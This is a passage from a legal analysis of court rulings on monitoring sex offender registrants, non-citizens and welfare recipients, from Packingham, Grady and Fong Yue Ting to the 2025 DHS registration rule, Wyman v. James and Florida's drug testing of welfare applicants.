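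A Michigan appeals court decided in 2026 that the state's 2021 registration law was punishment but could constitutionally be applied to earlier offences, according to Michigan Courts' guide for judges. On 9 September 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the state could not use the law to extend registration for people who had offended before July 2011. About 43,000 people were registered or required to register at the time, and within days the police had removed more than 20,000, according to The Daily News' *Court order results in thousands taken off sex offender registry* (2026). A county prosecutor soon complained that some of the removals were mistakes, in a statement quoted in *Berrien County prosecutor says names were incorrectly removed from sex offender registry* (2026), on the news list of ACSOL, a group that campaigns for registrants.

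This let an unusually large number of people leave a surveillance tier, regardless of the risk they posed. A man who offended in June 2011 could leave the registry, while another who committed the same crime that August had to stay on it. The ban on ex post facto laws protects only people who offended before the rules took effect.

Michigan's judges have also objected to how some people were put on the registry. In 2024 they ruled for a man the state wanted to register for a nonsexual crime, holding his wife and two children at gunpoint. In July 2026, according to ACSOL, they struck down part of a rule that put people with very old sex convictions on the registry if they later committed any felony. That case involved James Ellis, who had pleaded guilty to attempted rape in Illinois in 1983 and had never had to register for it.

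### Free speech after a sentence

Registrants can sometimes defeat a law without proving that it is punitive. Lester Packingham was twenty-one when he had sex with a thirteen-year-old girl in 2002, and North Carolina put him on its registry. The state later made it a crime for registrants to use social networking sites that admit children. In 2010, after a judge dismissed his traffic ticket, Packingham thanked God on Facebook. A police officer found the post, and prosecutors convicted him under the law. They had prosecuted more than a thousand people under it.

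In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), all eight justices who took part ruled for Packingham. Kennedy's majority opinion compared social media to a public square and held that the state had barred registrants from far more speech than it needed to. He wrote that the state could instead forbid them to contact children. He also called it a "troubling fact" that the law imposed severe restrictions on people who had completed their sentences, but said that the case did not raise that issue. He had expressed no such concern in his majority opinion in the Alaska case, but Alaska's law required less of registrants.

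Goldsmith's ruling on email addresses also rested on free speech, but the limits of this protection are uncertain. In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit lifted an injunction against a Kentucky law that makes some registrants show their full legal names on social media. According to Law360's *6th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Social Media Sex Offender Disclosure Dispute* (2026), the judges thought the law might apply to some conduct that the First Amendment does not cover.

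### GPS tracking for life

Torrey Grady's case tested whether a state could attach a tracking device to a man who had finished his sentence. North Carolina had convicted him of a sexual offence in 1997 and of taking indecent liberties with a child in 2006. State law classified anyone with two such convictions as a recidivist and required satellite tracking for life. In 2013, a judge ordered Grady to wear the device.

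Grady argued that making him wear a tracking device was an unconstitutional search. The state courts ruled that the Supreme Court's decisions on GPS devices did not apply to a civil programme. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in a short unsigned opinion. It held that attaching a device to someone's body without his consent, in order to track him, is a search even if the programme is civil. The Court had upheld Alaska's registry as a civil measure, but North Carolina still had to show that its search was reasonable.

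In 2019 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled for Grady and for everyone else who was no longer on probation, parole or other supervision and was tracked by satellite only because they were recidivists. Markham put their number at more than 200 in *Satellite-Based Monitoring Is Unconstitutional for All Unsupervised Recidivists*.

The judges were troubled that the programme enrolled recidivists automatically and was hard to leave. A trial judge had to order lifetime tracking for every recidivist without assessing the person or the details of his crimes. People could petition the state's parole commission to have the device removed, but the commission had refused every petition it received. Grady's device weighed about half a pound, and he had to stay beside a wall socket for two hours a day while it charged. The state called this an inconvenience, but the judges disagreed.

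On the other side, the state had produced no empirical evidence that tracking prevented crimes or helped solve them. By requiring such evidence, the court demanded more of the state than the US Supreme Court had demanded of California in Samson's case.

The ruling did not help recidivists who were still under supervision, and their tracking remained automatic. Markham noted that the state had already switched to a lighter device with a removable battery, which raised the question of how much the state would have to change before it could try again.

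In *State v. Hilton* (2021), the same court narrowed the ruling. State law classed Donald Hilton's crime as aggravated, and a lower court had allowed the state to track him only until his supervision ended. Chief Justice Paul Newby, who had dissented in Grady's case, wrote for a majority that approved tracking aggravated offenders for life. He relied on research and earlier decisions to find that tracking generally deters offenders and helps the police catch them, so prosecutors did not have to prove its effectiveness in each case. The 2019 ruling still applied to the recidivists it had named, but the lack of proof that had led the court to strike down the programme for them no longer prevented the state from tracking aggravated offenders.

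The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, had been more receptive to lifetime tracking from the start. Michael Belleau had sexually assaulted two children. After his prison term, Wisconsin held him in civil commitment, which confines people whom a court considers likely to commit more sexual violence. The state released him in 2010 because psychologists no longer thought he was more likely than not to reoffend. He was under no supervision, but a 2006 law required him to wear a GPS monitor for life.

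In *Belleau v. Wall* (2016), Judge Richard Posner upheld Wisconsin's requirement that Michael Belleau wear a GPS ankle monitor for life. Belleau was seventy-three, and his estimated risk of reoffending was between 8 and 16 per cent. Posner wrote that even on those figures Belleau could not be thought "just a harmless old guy". He also held that the tracking was not retroactive punishment, because its purpose was prevention.

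Posner's treatment of privacy is the weaker part of the opinion. He reasoned that the monitor took very little privacy from Belleau beyond what he had already lost through his convictions and his public entry on the registry. If judges compare each new measure only with the ones before it, they may never consider their combined effect. Batchelder did consider it in the Michigan case later that year, which is partly why she reached a different answer. Judge Joel Flaum agreed with Posner's result but found the case closer, and would have decided it under the special needs doctrine.

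### The chance of review in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights and the UK Supreme Court both ruled on registration at about this time. In their cases, the state had to show that registration was proportionate even if it had persuaded judges that registration was not punishment.

*Gardel v. France* (2009) concerned a man whom a French court had sentenced to fifteen years in prison for raping a minor. The year after his sentencing, France created a sex offender database and automatically added him to it, where he could be kept for up to thirty years. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that registration was preventive and not a penalty, so it was not unlawful retroactive punishment. The court considered his right to private life separately and found no violation, largely because he could ask a prosecutor to delete his entry and take a refusal to a judge. Only certain authorities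 could consult the database, and they had to keep its contents confidential.

British law required anyone sentenced to thirty months or more for a sexual offence to notify the police for life of their address and foreign travel, with no way to end the duty. Two men challenged this. One, known as F, was eleven when he raped a six-year-old boy. The other, Angus Thompson, had served a sentence for indecently assaulting his daughter.

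In *R (F and Thompson) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010), the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared the law incompatible with Article 8. Lord Phillips accepted that a lifelong duty could be justified for someone who remained dangerous. But he thought some offenders might be able to show that they were no longer dangerous, and that monitoring them after that would serve no purpose. The British law was disproportionate because it took no account of present danger, the same feature that had allowed Connecticut to win its case in 2003.

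A declaration of this kind leaves the law in force. Ministers disliked the ruling and promised to change as little as possible. Since 2012, adults in England and Wales have been able to ask for a review after fifteen years on the register, and people who offended as children can ask after eight years. The police make the first decision, and anyone they refuse can appeal to a magistrates' court. Grady, by contrast, could have applied only to a commission that had refused everyone else who asked.

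## Court rulings on non-citizens

American judges justified monitoring non-citizens by the government's power to decide who may enter the country and stay there. The Supreme Court first applied that power to a registration scheme in 1893. Judges could not justify the monitoring as part of a sentence, because most non-citizens have not been convicted of a crime.

### Certificates for Chinese labourers

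The Geary Act of 1892 gave Chinese labourers living in the United States one year to obtain a certificate of residence. Officers could arrest any labourer without one, and a judge had to order his deportation unless he could show that illness, an accident or another unavoidable cause had kept him from getting it. He also had to prove, through "at least one credible white witness", that he was living in the country when the Act passed. Chinese community organisations in San Francisco advised the labourers not to register, and most refused to register on this advice.

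In *Fong Yue Ting v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by five votes to three. The case concerned three men arrested in New York. Two had never applied for certificates, and the third, Lee Joe, had been turned down because his witnesses were Chinese. Justice Horace Gray wrote that a nation's right to deport foreigners is as "absolute and unqualified" as its right to keep them out. In his view, Congress could require certificates as a way to exercise that right and could decide what evidence to accept. He defended the requirement for white witnesses by repeating an earlier claim that Chinese witnesses did not take oaths seriously.

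Gray also held that deportation is not a punishment for a crime, so the men had no right to a jury trial. Kennedy later reasoned similarly about Alaska's sex offender registry.

Justice Stephen Field wrote the 1889 decision that let Congress turn Chinese labourers away at the border, but he dissented in 1893 because he thought people already living in the country had rights that new arrivals lacked. Justice David Brewer, also dissenting, wrote that everyone knows it is punishment to be taken from home, family and business and sent across an ocean. He asked who could be sure that Congress would not use the same power against other classes of people tomorrow.

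Three years later, in *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896), the Court ruled that the government could not sentence Chinese people to hard labour for being in the country unlawfully without first giving them a trial. It could still require them to register, and it could still deport them without a trial.

In 1882 Congress barred Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens, and it did not lift the bar until 1943. Their American-born children were citizens under an 1898 Supreme Court ruling on a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents.

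### Pennsylvania's identity cards

In 1939 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring most adult non-citizens to register every year, pay a dollar, carry an identity card and show it to any police officer who asked. Congress passed its own registration law the following year. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's law by six votes to three because a state may not add its own requirements to a complete federal scheme.

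Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion also said that Americans had long opposed laws that single out non-citizens as especially dangerous. He believed Congress had chosen one national registration system partly to protect law-abiding people from "inquisitorial practices and police surveillance", which might create the disloyalty that officials feared. Black noted that the federal law did not require anyone to carry a card.

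Congress could end this protection, and did so in 1952 by requiring registered adults to carry proof of registration "at all times", as Judge Trevor McFadden recounts in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2025). By then, officials had largely stopped using the registration system. From 1950 the only registration forms were for people with legal status, so most people who had entered illegally had no way to register. In 1960 officials deleted the carrying requirement from their regulations, although it remained in the statute.

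### Plenary power

Under the plenary power doctrine, which grew out of the Chinese cases, courts give Congress and the president very wide latitude over immigration and rarely second-guess how they treat non-citizens. States do not have this latitude.

Carmen Richardson moved from Mexico to Arizona in 1956 and later became disabled. Arizona refused her benefits because she was not a citizen and had lived in the country for less than fifteen years. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for her. Justice Blackmun called non-citizens "a prime example of a 'discrete and insular' minority", meaning one that cannot easily protect itself through politics, and held that courts must examine state laws against them as strictly as laws based on race. Arizona had argued that it could reserve its limited funds for its own citizens. Blackmun answered that non-citizens also pay taxes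 and may be drafted.

Five years later, the justices upheld a similar federal rule. Congress had limited part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to citizens and to permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), Justice Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress "regularly makes rules that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens". He wrote that Richardson's case was different because a state has no immigration policy to pursue, and for a state, a foreigner who moves there is much like an American who arrives from another state.

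The level of scrutiny therefore depends on which government made the rule. This distinction is hard to square with Blackmun's reason for protecting non-citizens, which applies equally well to federal laws, since non-citizens cannot vote for members of Congress either. The better defence of it is that some government has to run immigration policy and cannot do so without treating citizens and non-citizens differently. That defence is strongest for rules about entry, residence and removal. It is weaker as a reason for giving the government more power to investigate non-citizens for ordinary crimes, a point that European judges later made central to their reasoning.

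The doctrine also has a practical limit because officers cannot tell by looking who is a citizen. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), border patrol officers had stopped a car only because the people inside appeared to be of Mexican descent. The Supreme Court ruled the stop unconstitutional. It was willing to assume that Congress could admit foreigners on condition that they answer reasonable questions, but held that this could not reduce the rights of citizens whom officers might mistake for foreigners. In September 2025, the Court temporarily lifted an order that had barred immigration officers in Los Angeles from stopping people based solely on factors such as apparent ethnicity, accent and type of work. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the decision, wrote that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop but can be one relevant factor.

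### Special registration after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government ordered men and boys over sixteen from twenty-five countries to report to immigration offices if they were in the United States on temporary visas. All the countries except North Korea were predominantly Muslim. Officials photographed and fingerprinted those who reported and asked about their immigration status. Several men who complied then faced deportation because officials found they had no right to remain.

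In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two other states, ruled against men who argued that the government had chosen them for special registration because of their religion and nationality. Judge Ralph Winter wrote that the government had a rational security reason for its choice, because the September 11 attackers had come from predominantly Muslim countries and had taken advantage of lax immigration enforcement. He did not apply strict scrutiny, which a state would have faced if it had sorted its residents by national origin. The judges also did not require evidence that special registration caught terrorists. The program led to no terrorism convictions, according to States Newsroom's *Judges hear case on requiring immigrants without legal status to register* (2025).

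The men also invoked the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. In a holding that became important again in 2025, the court said they still had to show their passports and answer questions about their immigration status, because the programme's main purpose was to regulate immigration, not to prosecute crimes.

### The registration rule of 2025

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to ensure that all unregistered non-citizens complied with the registration law. On 12 March, DHS published a rule, effective 11 April, that created an online form, the G-325R, which anyone can use regardless of legal status. DHS estimated that between 2.2 and 3.2 million people would need to register, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge clears way for national registry for immigrants* (2025).

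DHS (2026) sets out the duties and penalties in the final rule, which took effect on 29 June 2026. All of them come from the statute.

| Duty | Who has it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Register and give fingerprints | Non-citizens aged 14 or over who stay 30 days or longer | $5,000 fine and six months in prison |
| Register a child under 14 | Parents and guardians | $5,000 fine and six months in prison |
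| Carry proof of registration at all times | Registered non-citizens aged 18 or over | $5,000 fine and 30 days in prison |
| Report a new address within ten days | Non-citizens who have to register | $5,000 fine and 30 days in prison; possible deportation |

Many people have already registered without realising it, because applying for a visa or permanent residence usually counts as registration. They do not need the new form, but adults must still carry proof of registration, which for permanent residents is the residence card. Diplomats are exempt, as are certain Indigenous people born in Canada who have a right to cross the border. The new form is mainly for people who crossed the border illegally and Canadian visitors who never received an entry record.

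A registrant opens an online account, completes the form and usually attends an appointment to give fingerprints, a photograph and a signature. DHS then posts a document to the account to download. The final rule expanded the list of papers that count as proof of registration, which includes an order for the holder's rapid deportation.

DHS received more than 4,000 comments on the 2025 registration rule, and most opposed it. Some commenters wrote that the rule left people who had crossed the border illegally with no safe choice, since they would have to admit the crossing on the form or commit a crime by not registering. DHS answered that any dilemma came from the statute and that nobody has a legally protected interest in "remaining undetected indefinitely". It traced its authority back to the Chinese exclusion cases of 1889 and 1893. Other commenters compared the rule to registration in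 Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa. DHS rejected the comparison and noted that Congress had repeatedly amended the registration law without repealing it.

On self-incrimination, DHS relied on the special registration ruling to argue that registration is regulatory. That is persuasive for passports and dates of entry, but the new form also includes questions about crimes for which the person has never been arrested, which goes further than the Second Circuit approved. DHS also says the purpose of registration is better immigration enforcement, and many registrants would be giving officials the evidence and the address needed to deport them. Because courts do not regard deportation as punishment, the Fifth Amendment gives registrants little protection against this.

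### The challenge to the rule

Four immigrant and farmworker organisations sued before the rule took effect. They argued that DHS should have invited public comments before issuing the rule and had not explained its decision properly, but they did not argue that registration was unconstitutional. The Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights (2025), the lead plaintiff, also warned in its complaint that the rule would affect citizens whom officials mistook for non-citizens. The Supreme Court had given a similar warning in 1975.

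On 10 April 2025, McFadden refused to block the rule because he thought the organisations had probably not shown standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy. The coalition expected thousands of people to ask it for help, but he considered this speculative and thought answering such requests was part of its ordinary work. He also gave little weight to statements about unnamed members, which he called hearsay within hearsay.

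The organisations then filed sworn statements from a dozen members. One, called Ana, said she feared being jailed because she could not complete the form. In a second *Memorandum Order* (2025), dated 12 June, McFadden accepted that the members had standing because the rule applied directly to them. He still refused to block the rule because he did not think they would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. None faced imminent prosecution, and he knew of no appeals court that had treated giving personal data to government officials as an irreparable injury, unless the data might reach outsiders.

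This is a narrower idea of harm than the European court's in *S. and Marper*, where merely keeping a DNA profile counted as an intrusion. The comparison is inexact because McFadden was deciding whether to grant an emergency remedy, not whether the rule was lawful. But a test that counts only leaks as harm misses most of the problem for people who mainly fear what the government itself will do with their address.

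The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also declined to halt the rule in August 2025. Courthouse News reported that the three judges, appointed by Presidents Reagan, Obama and Biden, did not think the organisations had met the "stringent" requirements. A different panel heard the full appeal on 18 December. States Newsroom reported that the judges seemed to doubt that the government was wrong to use the old statute, but were troubled by the form. Judge Patricia Millett said that asking people to confess to crimes no authority knew about was "a big step toward the 5th Amendment". She also objected that the form was only in English, and asked the government's lawyer whether officials could issue tax forms in ancient biblical Greek without first consulting the public. He said they could, because that would only change the procedure.

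The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* listed no ruling on the appeal as of early July 2026. By then DHS had issued the final rule and replied to the comments, which may make it harder for the organisations to win by arguing a lack of consultation. DHS also asked for views on further changes, such as no longer accepting work permits as proof of registration. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center, or ILRC (2026), objected that DHS was reserving the power to add more forms without consulting anyone.

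### Foreigners outside the country

Foreigners abroad have far fewer constitutional rights than non-citizens living in the United States. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a search by American agents of a Mexican man's homes in Mexico. Rehnquist took "the people" in the Fourth Amendment to mean members of the national community and others with sufficient connection to the country. The man was in an American jail at the time, but the Court did not consider that a sufficient connection.

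Congress wrote this distinction into surveillance law in 2008, when it added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section let the government collect emails, calls and messages from American communications companies without a warrant for each person. The government could target only people it reasonably believed were outside the United States and were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It also had to expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which covers far more than crime or terrorism. Each year a special court reviewed the government's general procedures for choosing targets and handling what it collected, but did not approve individual targets.

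Section 702 allowed the government to target a foreigner who had done nothing wrong. It did not allow the government to target an American in the same city who worked for the same company and knew the same things. For that, the government would ordinarily have needed an individual court order. Unlike parolees, foreigners are not all under surveillance, but all are exposed to collection on easier terms than Americans are.

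Most American arguments about section 702 have concerned Americans who talk to the targets. Their messages end up in the same databases as the targets' messages, and the FBI has searched those databases for information about these Americans. In the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident living in Brooklyn, a federal judge ruled in a decision released in January 2025 that some of these searches had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she let his conviction stand because officials had acted in good faith. A proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Congress then extended section 702 to April 2026. Surveillance can continue after the section expires, because the government may keep using its existing approvals until they run out, which can take up to a year. Neither the ruling nor the proposal offered foreign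 targets any more protection.

European courts have been more receptive to foreigners' claims. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that an American and an Italian living outside Britain could rely on Article 8 against British interception of their messages, because the interception took place in Britain.

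### Citizens who pose the same risk

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Britain passed a law that allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects, but not British ones, indefinitely without trial. It covered suspects the government wanted to deport but could not, usually because they faced torture in their own countries. Many were held in Belmarsh prison in London. Detainees could leave prison at any time if another country would take them, and two did.

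In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), known as the Belmarsh case, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one against the government over its detention of foreign terrorism suspects. The government presented detention as an immigration measure, which would have made nationality an obvious reason for treating the suspects differently. Lord Bingham regarded it as a security measure, so the right comparison was with British suspects. A committee of senior politicians had reported that nearly half of international terrorism suspects were British. If the country could manage the threat from British suspects without detaining them, the government had not explained why it needed to detain the foreign ones. Letting dangerous suspects go free abroad also made little sense if the aim was to prevent terrorism.

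Bingham quoted Justice Jackson's 1949 opinion on burdens that fall on only a few people. Parliament responded in 2005 by replacing detention with control orders, which applied to citizens and foreigners alike and could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. The former detainees left prison but were still closely watched, and some British citizens became subject to new restrictions. Requiring equal treatment can therefore increase surveillance of the majority as well as reduce it for the minority.

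The Belmarsh case was about imprisonment, which is much more serious than registration. In *Huber v Germany* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question about a register. Heinz Huber, an Austrian insurance agent who had moved to Germany in 1996, argued that Germany's central register of foreigners was discriminatory because Germans appeared only in local registers. The central register covered foreigners who lived in Germany for more than three months and recorded details such as their passports, marital status and dates of entry and exit. Police and security services could consult it.

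The judges considered each use of the register separately. Germany could keep information about Huber to apply its rules on residence, provided the register held only what was needed for that purpose and centralizing the information made the work more effective. Germany did not need names to produce statistics. It could not use a special register of citizens from other EU countries to fight crime, because fighting crime means prosecuting offenders whatever their nationality.

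This approach is more precise than either American line of cases. Under plenary power, a federal immigration purpose tends to justify the whole programme. The judges in *Huber* accepted the immigration purpose, then asked whether it covered each thing officials were doing with the data. But Huber won because EU law forbids discrimination between EU citizens on grounds of nationality, and a Turkish or Nigerian resident on the same register could not have relied on that rule.

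### GPS tags on migrants in Britain

Some migrants have no obvious citizen to compare themselves with. Since August 2021, British law has required the Home Office, the interior ministry, to put electronic tags on people who are on immigration bail and facing deportation, usually because of a criminal conviction. Officials must make an exception if a tag would be impractical or would breach the person's human rights. The tags record the wearer's location continuously. A British citizen with the same conviction might go home untagged after finishing his sentence. But the government tags migrants partly to stop them from disappearing before it can deport them, and it cannot deport a citizen.

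In 2024 the argument was therefore mostly about whether the tags were proportionate and whether officials were following the rules. In *ADL and others*, the High Court found that the Home Office had breached the Article 8 rights of people it had kept tagged without the regular reviews its own policy required. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found a breach in the case of Mark Nelson, who was fighting deportation to Jamaica. In March the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had also ruled against a Home Office trial that tagged up to 600 people who had reached Britain by irregular routes. The Home Office had not properly assessed how far constant tracking would intrude on their privacy, or whether something less intrusive would work.

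None of these decisions stopped the government from tagging migrants as a class, but they required officials to consider each person and to keep checking that the tag was still needed. The UK Supreme Court had required much the same for sex offenders in 2010. In the United States, where the immigration agency ICE also fits people with ankle monitors, constitutional arguments would have to start with the government's plenary power over immigration.

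## Court rulings on welfare recipients

Governments usually defend the monitoring of welfare recipients by arguing that recipients take public money and have agreed to the conditions attached to it, since they cannot defend it as part of a criminal sentence or as border control. American judges have disagreed about how much weight to give that agreement when the recipient has no other income.

### Dawn raids in Alameda County

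At 6:30 on a Sunday morning in January 1963, social workers in Alameda County, California, set out in pairs to search the homes of families on welfare. The operation covered 422 homes. A family's own social worker knocked at the front door while a colleague watched the back. The pair then looked in beds, closets and bathrooms for "unauthorized males", because the income of a man living as the mother's husband could reduce her children's grant.

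The county left suspicious cases, which its fraud unit handled, out of the raids. It told social workers to choose at least half the homes at random from families they did not suspect. The welfare director wanted to show a sceptical public that the great majority of recipients were entitled to their money. Benny Parrish, a social worker, discussed the order with his superior for a week and then refused to take part. The county dismissed him for insubordination.

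In *Parrish v. Civil Service Commission* (1967), the Supreme Court of California ruled for Parrish by six votes to one. No family had dared to turn the searchers away, and the county argued that the families had consented. Justice Mathew Tobriner answered that such consent meant nothing when the person at the door had "virtually unlimited power over their very livelihood".

Tobriner added that even genuine consent would not have made the raids constitutional. A government that required people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit had to show that the condition served the benefit's purpose, that its value to the public clearly outweighed the harm to the right, and that no less intrusive means would work. Alameda County plainly failed the last requirement. When its investigators suspected a family of fraud, they watched the house from outside until they had grounds to ask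 to go in, so suspected families received more protection than families they did not suspect.

### Barbara James and her caseworker

By 1967 the county had given up dawn raids, and state and federal rules forbade them, but many states still required ordinary home visits from a caseworker. In New York, Barbara James received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families. In May 1969 a caseworker wrote to tell her that she would visit the following week. James offered to answer relevant questions anywhere except in her home. The city decided to end her payments, the only income she and her two-year-old son had.

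A lower court sided with James, but in *Wyman v. James* (1971) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, first argued that the visit was not a search. He conceded that it was partly investigative but did not think it resembled a search for evidence of crime. New York did not force its way in or prosecute anyone for refusing. If James refused, her payments stopped, but no search took place. Justice Byron White joined the majority opinion except for this part.

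The argument holds when no visit takes place, but it does not show that a completed visit is not a search. In 1967 the Court had ruled that people could demand a warrant before admitting housing and fire inspectors, who were not looking for evidence of ordinary crimes either. Blackmun distinguished those cases because the people who refused entry faced prosecution. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, replied that the Fourth Amendment depends on what officials do, not on "the size of the club" they hold over people who resist. He added that a warehouse owner in one of those cases had received a suspended fine of $100, while James stood to lose everything she lived on.

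Blackmun went on to hold that the visit would be reasonable even if it were a search, and gave eleven reasons. The most important were these:

- The programme existed for the child, whose needs came before the mother's claim of privacy.
- Anyone who gives to charity wants to know how the money is used, and the public may expect at least as much.
- James had several days' written notice, and the rules prohibited forced entry, snooping and visits outside working hours.
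- The visitor was a caseworker, not a police officer, and Blackmun trusted her to be "a friend to one in need".
- Documents and office interviews could not always prove that a child lived in the home.
- A warrant would make matters worse, since officials could get one without telling James and then enter by force.

Some of this rested on thin evidence. Twelve other recipients had sworn that caseworkers usually came without notice, and the caseworkers' own union told the Court that its members were badly trained or untrained. Marshall noted that New York did not require the caseworker to see the child during the visit, which made it an unreliable way to check on his welfare. Blackmun's point about warrants is better, but it assumes a judge would approve a search of James's home on the same weak grounds the caseworker had for wanting to visit.

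Blackmun dealt last with the loss of benefits. He compared James to a taxpayer who claims a deduction, declines to show the tax authority any proof, and has to pay more tax as a result. James was likewise free to refuse, he wrote, and "the choice is entirely hers". He thought she was in the same position as someone who had never applied.

Marshall found the comparison faulty because James had offered proof. He said her case would be comparable only if the tax authority insisted on sending an agent into the home of everyone who claimed an exemption for a child. Justice William Douglas, in a separate dissent, asked whether a government could use its spending to "buy up" constitutional rights. The Court had already ruled that a state could not deny unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist because she would not work on Saturdays, her Sabbath, even though she, like James, could have kept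 her right by giving up the money. Lawyers call the principle behind that ruling the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, and Tobriner had applied California's version of it to the raids. Blackmun did not explain why the doctrine protected the Adventist but not James.

Justice Blackmun left room for a different result in a case of mass raids at dawn. Sixteen years later, in the case of the Wisconsin probationer Joseph Griffin, Blackmun wanted a judge to approve home searches. The two positions are consistent only if a caseworker's visit is milder than a search.

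### Farmers who received more

Douglas compared James with other people who received public money. In 1969 the federal government paid farmers almost $4 billion, partly for not growing certain crops. Nearly 129,000 of them received $5,000 or more, and five received at least $1 million. He doubted that the Court would let inspectors into a prosperous cotton farmer's home on the same terms. He would have applied the same rule to the homes of welfare recipients, government employees and government contractors.

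Marshall made a similar point about child abuse, which also happens in families with money. He asked whether the majority would allow compulsory visits to every American home to look for it. If not, the Court seemed to be assuming that poverty made a mother more likely to harm her child.

Parents are a closer comparison to James than farmers are. An inspector can check a farm subsidy by looking at a field, but James's entitlement depended partly on who lived in her flat. A tax exemption for a child also depends on family circumstances, and the tax authority administered it without home visits. The majority therefore needed another reason to treat James differently, and the one it relied on most was that the caseworker was there to help.

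### Fraud investigators in San Diego

In 1997 the district attorney of San Diego County, California, started sending fraud investigators to the homes of people who applied for welfare. The programme, called Project 100%, included applicants who were not suspected of anything. The investigators were sworn peace officers, unarmed and in plain clothes. They told applicants to expect a visit but not when it would be. They interviewed the applicant and then walked through the home for five or ten minutes, checking that a child lived there and that a parent reported as absent did not. They could ask to see inside closets and cabinets.

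According to the ACLU of San Diego, Rocio Sanchez was moving into a new flat when an investigator came to the back door. He asked why she and her husband had separated and questioned her about a man's shirt and shoes in the closet. The clothes belonged to her brother. She became the lead plaintiff in a class action.

The Ninth Circuit's *Sanchez v. County of San Diego* (2006) upheld the county's programme of home visits to welfare applicants by two votes to one. Judge Wallace Tashima wrote that *Wyman v. James*, the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling on New York's home visits, "directly controls", so the San Diego visits were not searches. As in New York, officials were checking eligibility, needed permission to enter and imposed no penalty for refusal except denying benefits. The investigators had to report any crimes they noticed, but no visit had led to a prosecution for welfare fraud.

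Tashima added that the visits would be reasonable even if they were searches, relying partly on the special needs doctrine. He cited Griffin's case for the idea that a person's relationship with the state can reduce the privacy they can expect, even at home. Griffin was serving a criminal sentence, while Sanchez had only applied for welfare.

The county showed that its rejection rate for applications had risen from 40.6 to 47.7 per cent after five years of the programme. This is weak evidence that the visits caught fraud, because the county generally rejected anyone who refused a visit. Some of the increase may have come from eligible people who did not want an investigator in their home.

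Judge Raymond Fisher's dissent focused on how much San Diego's program differed from New York's. The Supreme Court had described New York's caseworker as responsible for a family's welfare, whereas San Diego trained its investigators not to give applicants advice. Fisher accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a special need, but did not think it was strong enough to justify searching the homes of people who were not under suspicion. He also pointed to another recent Ninth Circuit decision, which had protected people awaiting trial from searches without probable cause, so people charged with a crime now had more protection than welfare applicants.

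In *Sanchez v. County of San Diego* (2007), the plaintiffs asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, but the request did not win the votes of a majority of the court's active judges. Judge Harry Pregerson dissented from that refusal on behalf of seven judges. He wrote that the two programmes had little in common beyond the words "home visits", and called the case "nothing less than an attack on the poor". Like Douglas, he noted that nobody searched the medicine cabinets of farmers who received subsidies. Kozinski, who had dissented in the DNA case, dissented separately for Fisher's reasons.

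Pregerson also wrote that investigators went through laundry and rubbish. Tashima had found evidence of only one investigator looking in a laundry basket, at the applicant's suggestion. But Pregerson's objection to treating the visits as consensual does not depend on these details. Applicants learned that the visit was mandatory, and nobody told them they could refuse.

Applicants later challenged Project 100% in the California courts. Their *Opening Brief* (2019) cited stress, stigma and having to stay at home for the visit. The County of San Diego's *Respondent's Brief* (2020) answered that every applicant received a visit regardless of race or gender. That is a good answer to an applicant who says the county treated her worse than other applicants, but it does not address Pregerson's complaint, which was about people who were not applicants.

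### Drug tests in Florida

Florida lost in court over a different kind of search. In 2011 it began requiring a urine test for drugs from everyone who applied for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which had replaced James's benefit in 1996. Applicants paid $24 to $45 for the test, and the state refunded those who passed. Those who failed lost eligibility for a year, or for six months if they completed treatment and passed another test.

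Luis Lebron, a Navy veteran and student who was raising a five-year-old son and caring for his disabled mother, refused the drug test. He would otherwise have qualified for at most $241 a month. A judge stopped the programme after less than four months. In that time 4,046 people took the test and 108 of them, or 2.67 per cent, tested positive, most often for marijuana. The ACLU of Florida, which represented Lebron, compared this rate with estimates that more than 8 per cent of Floridians used drugs.

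The true rate of drug use among applicants may have been higher. Another 2,306 people who otherwise qualified never completed their applications, and the state argued that some were avoiding the test. But it could not say how many had dropped out for this reason and how many because they lacked the money or transport. Applicants also had ten days to take the test, which gave many drug users time to abstain. In an earlier Florida study, researchers had screened applicants with a questionnaire and tested those who seemed likely to use drugs. About 5.2 per cent of all the applicants who completed the process tested positive.

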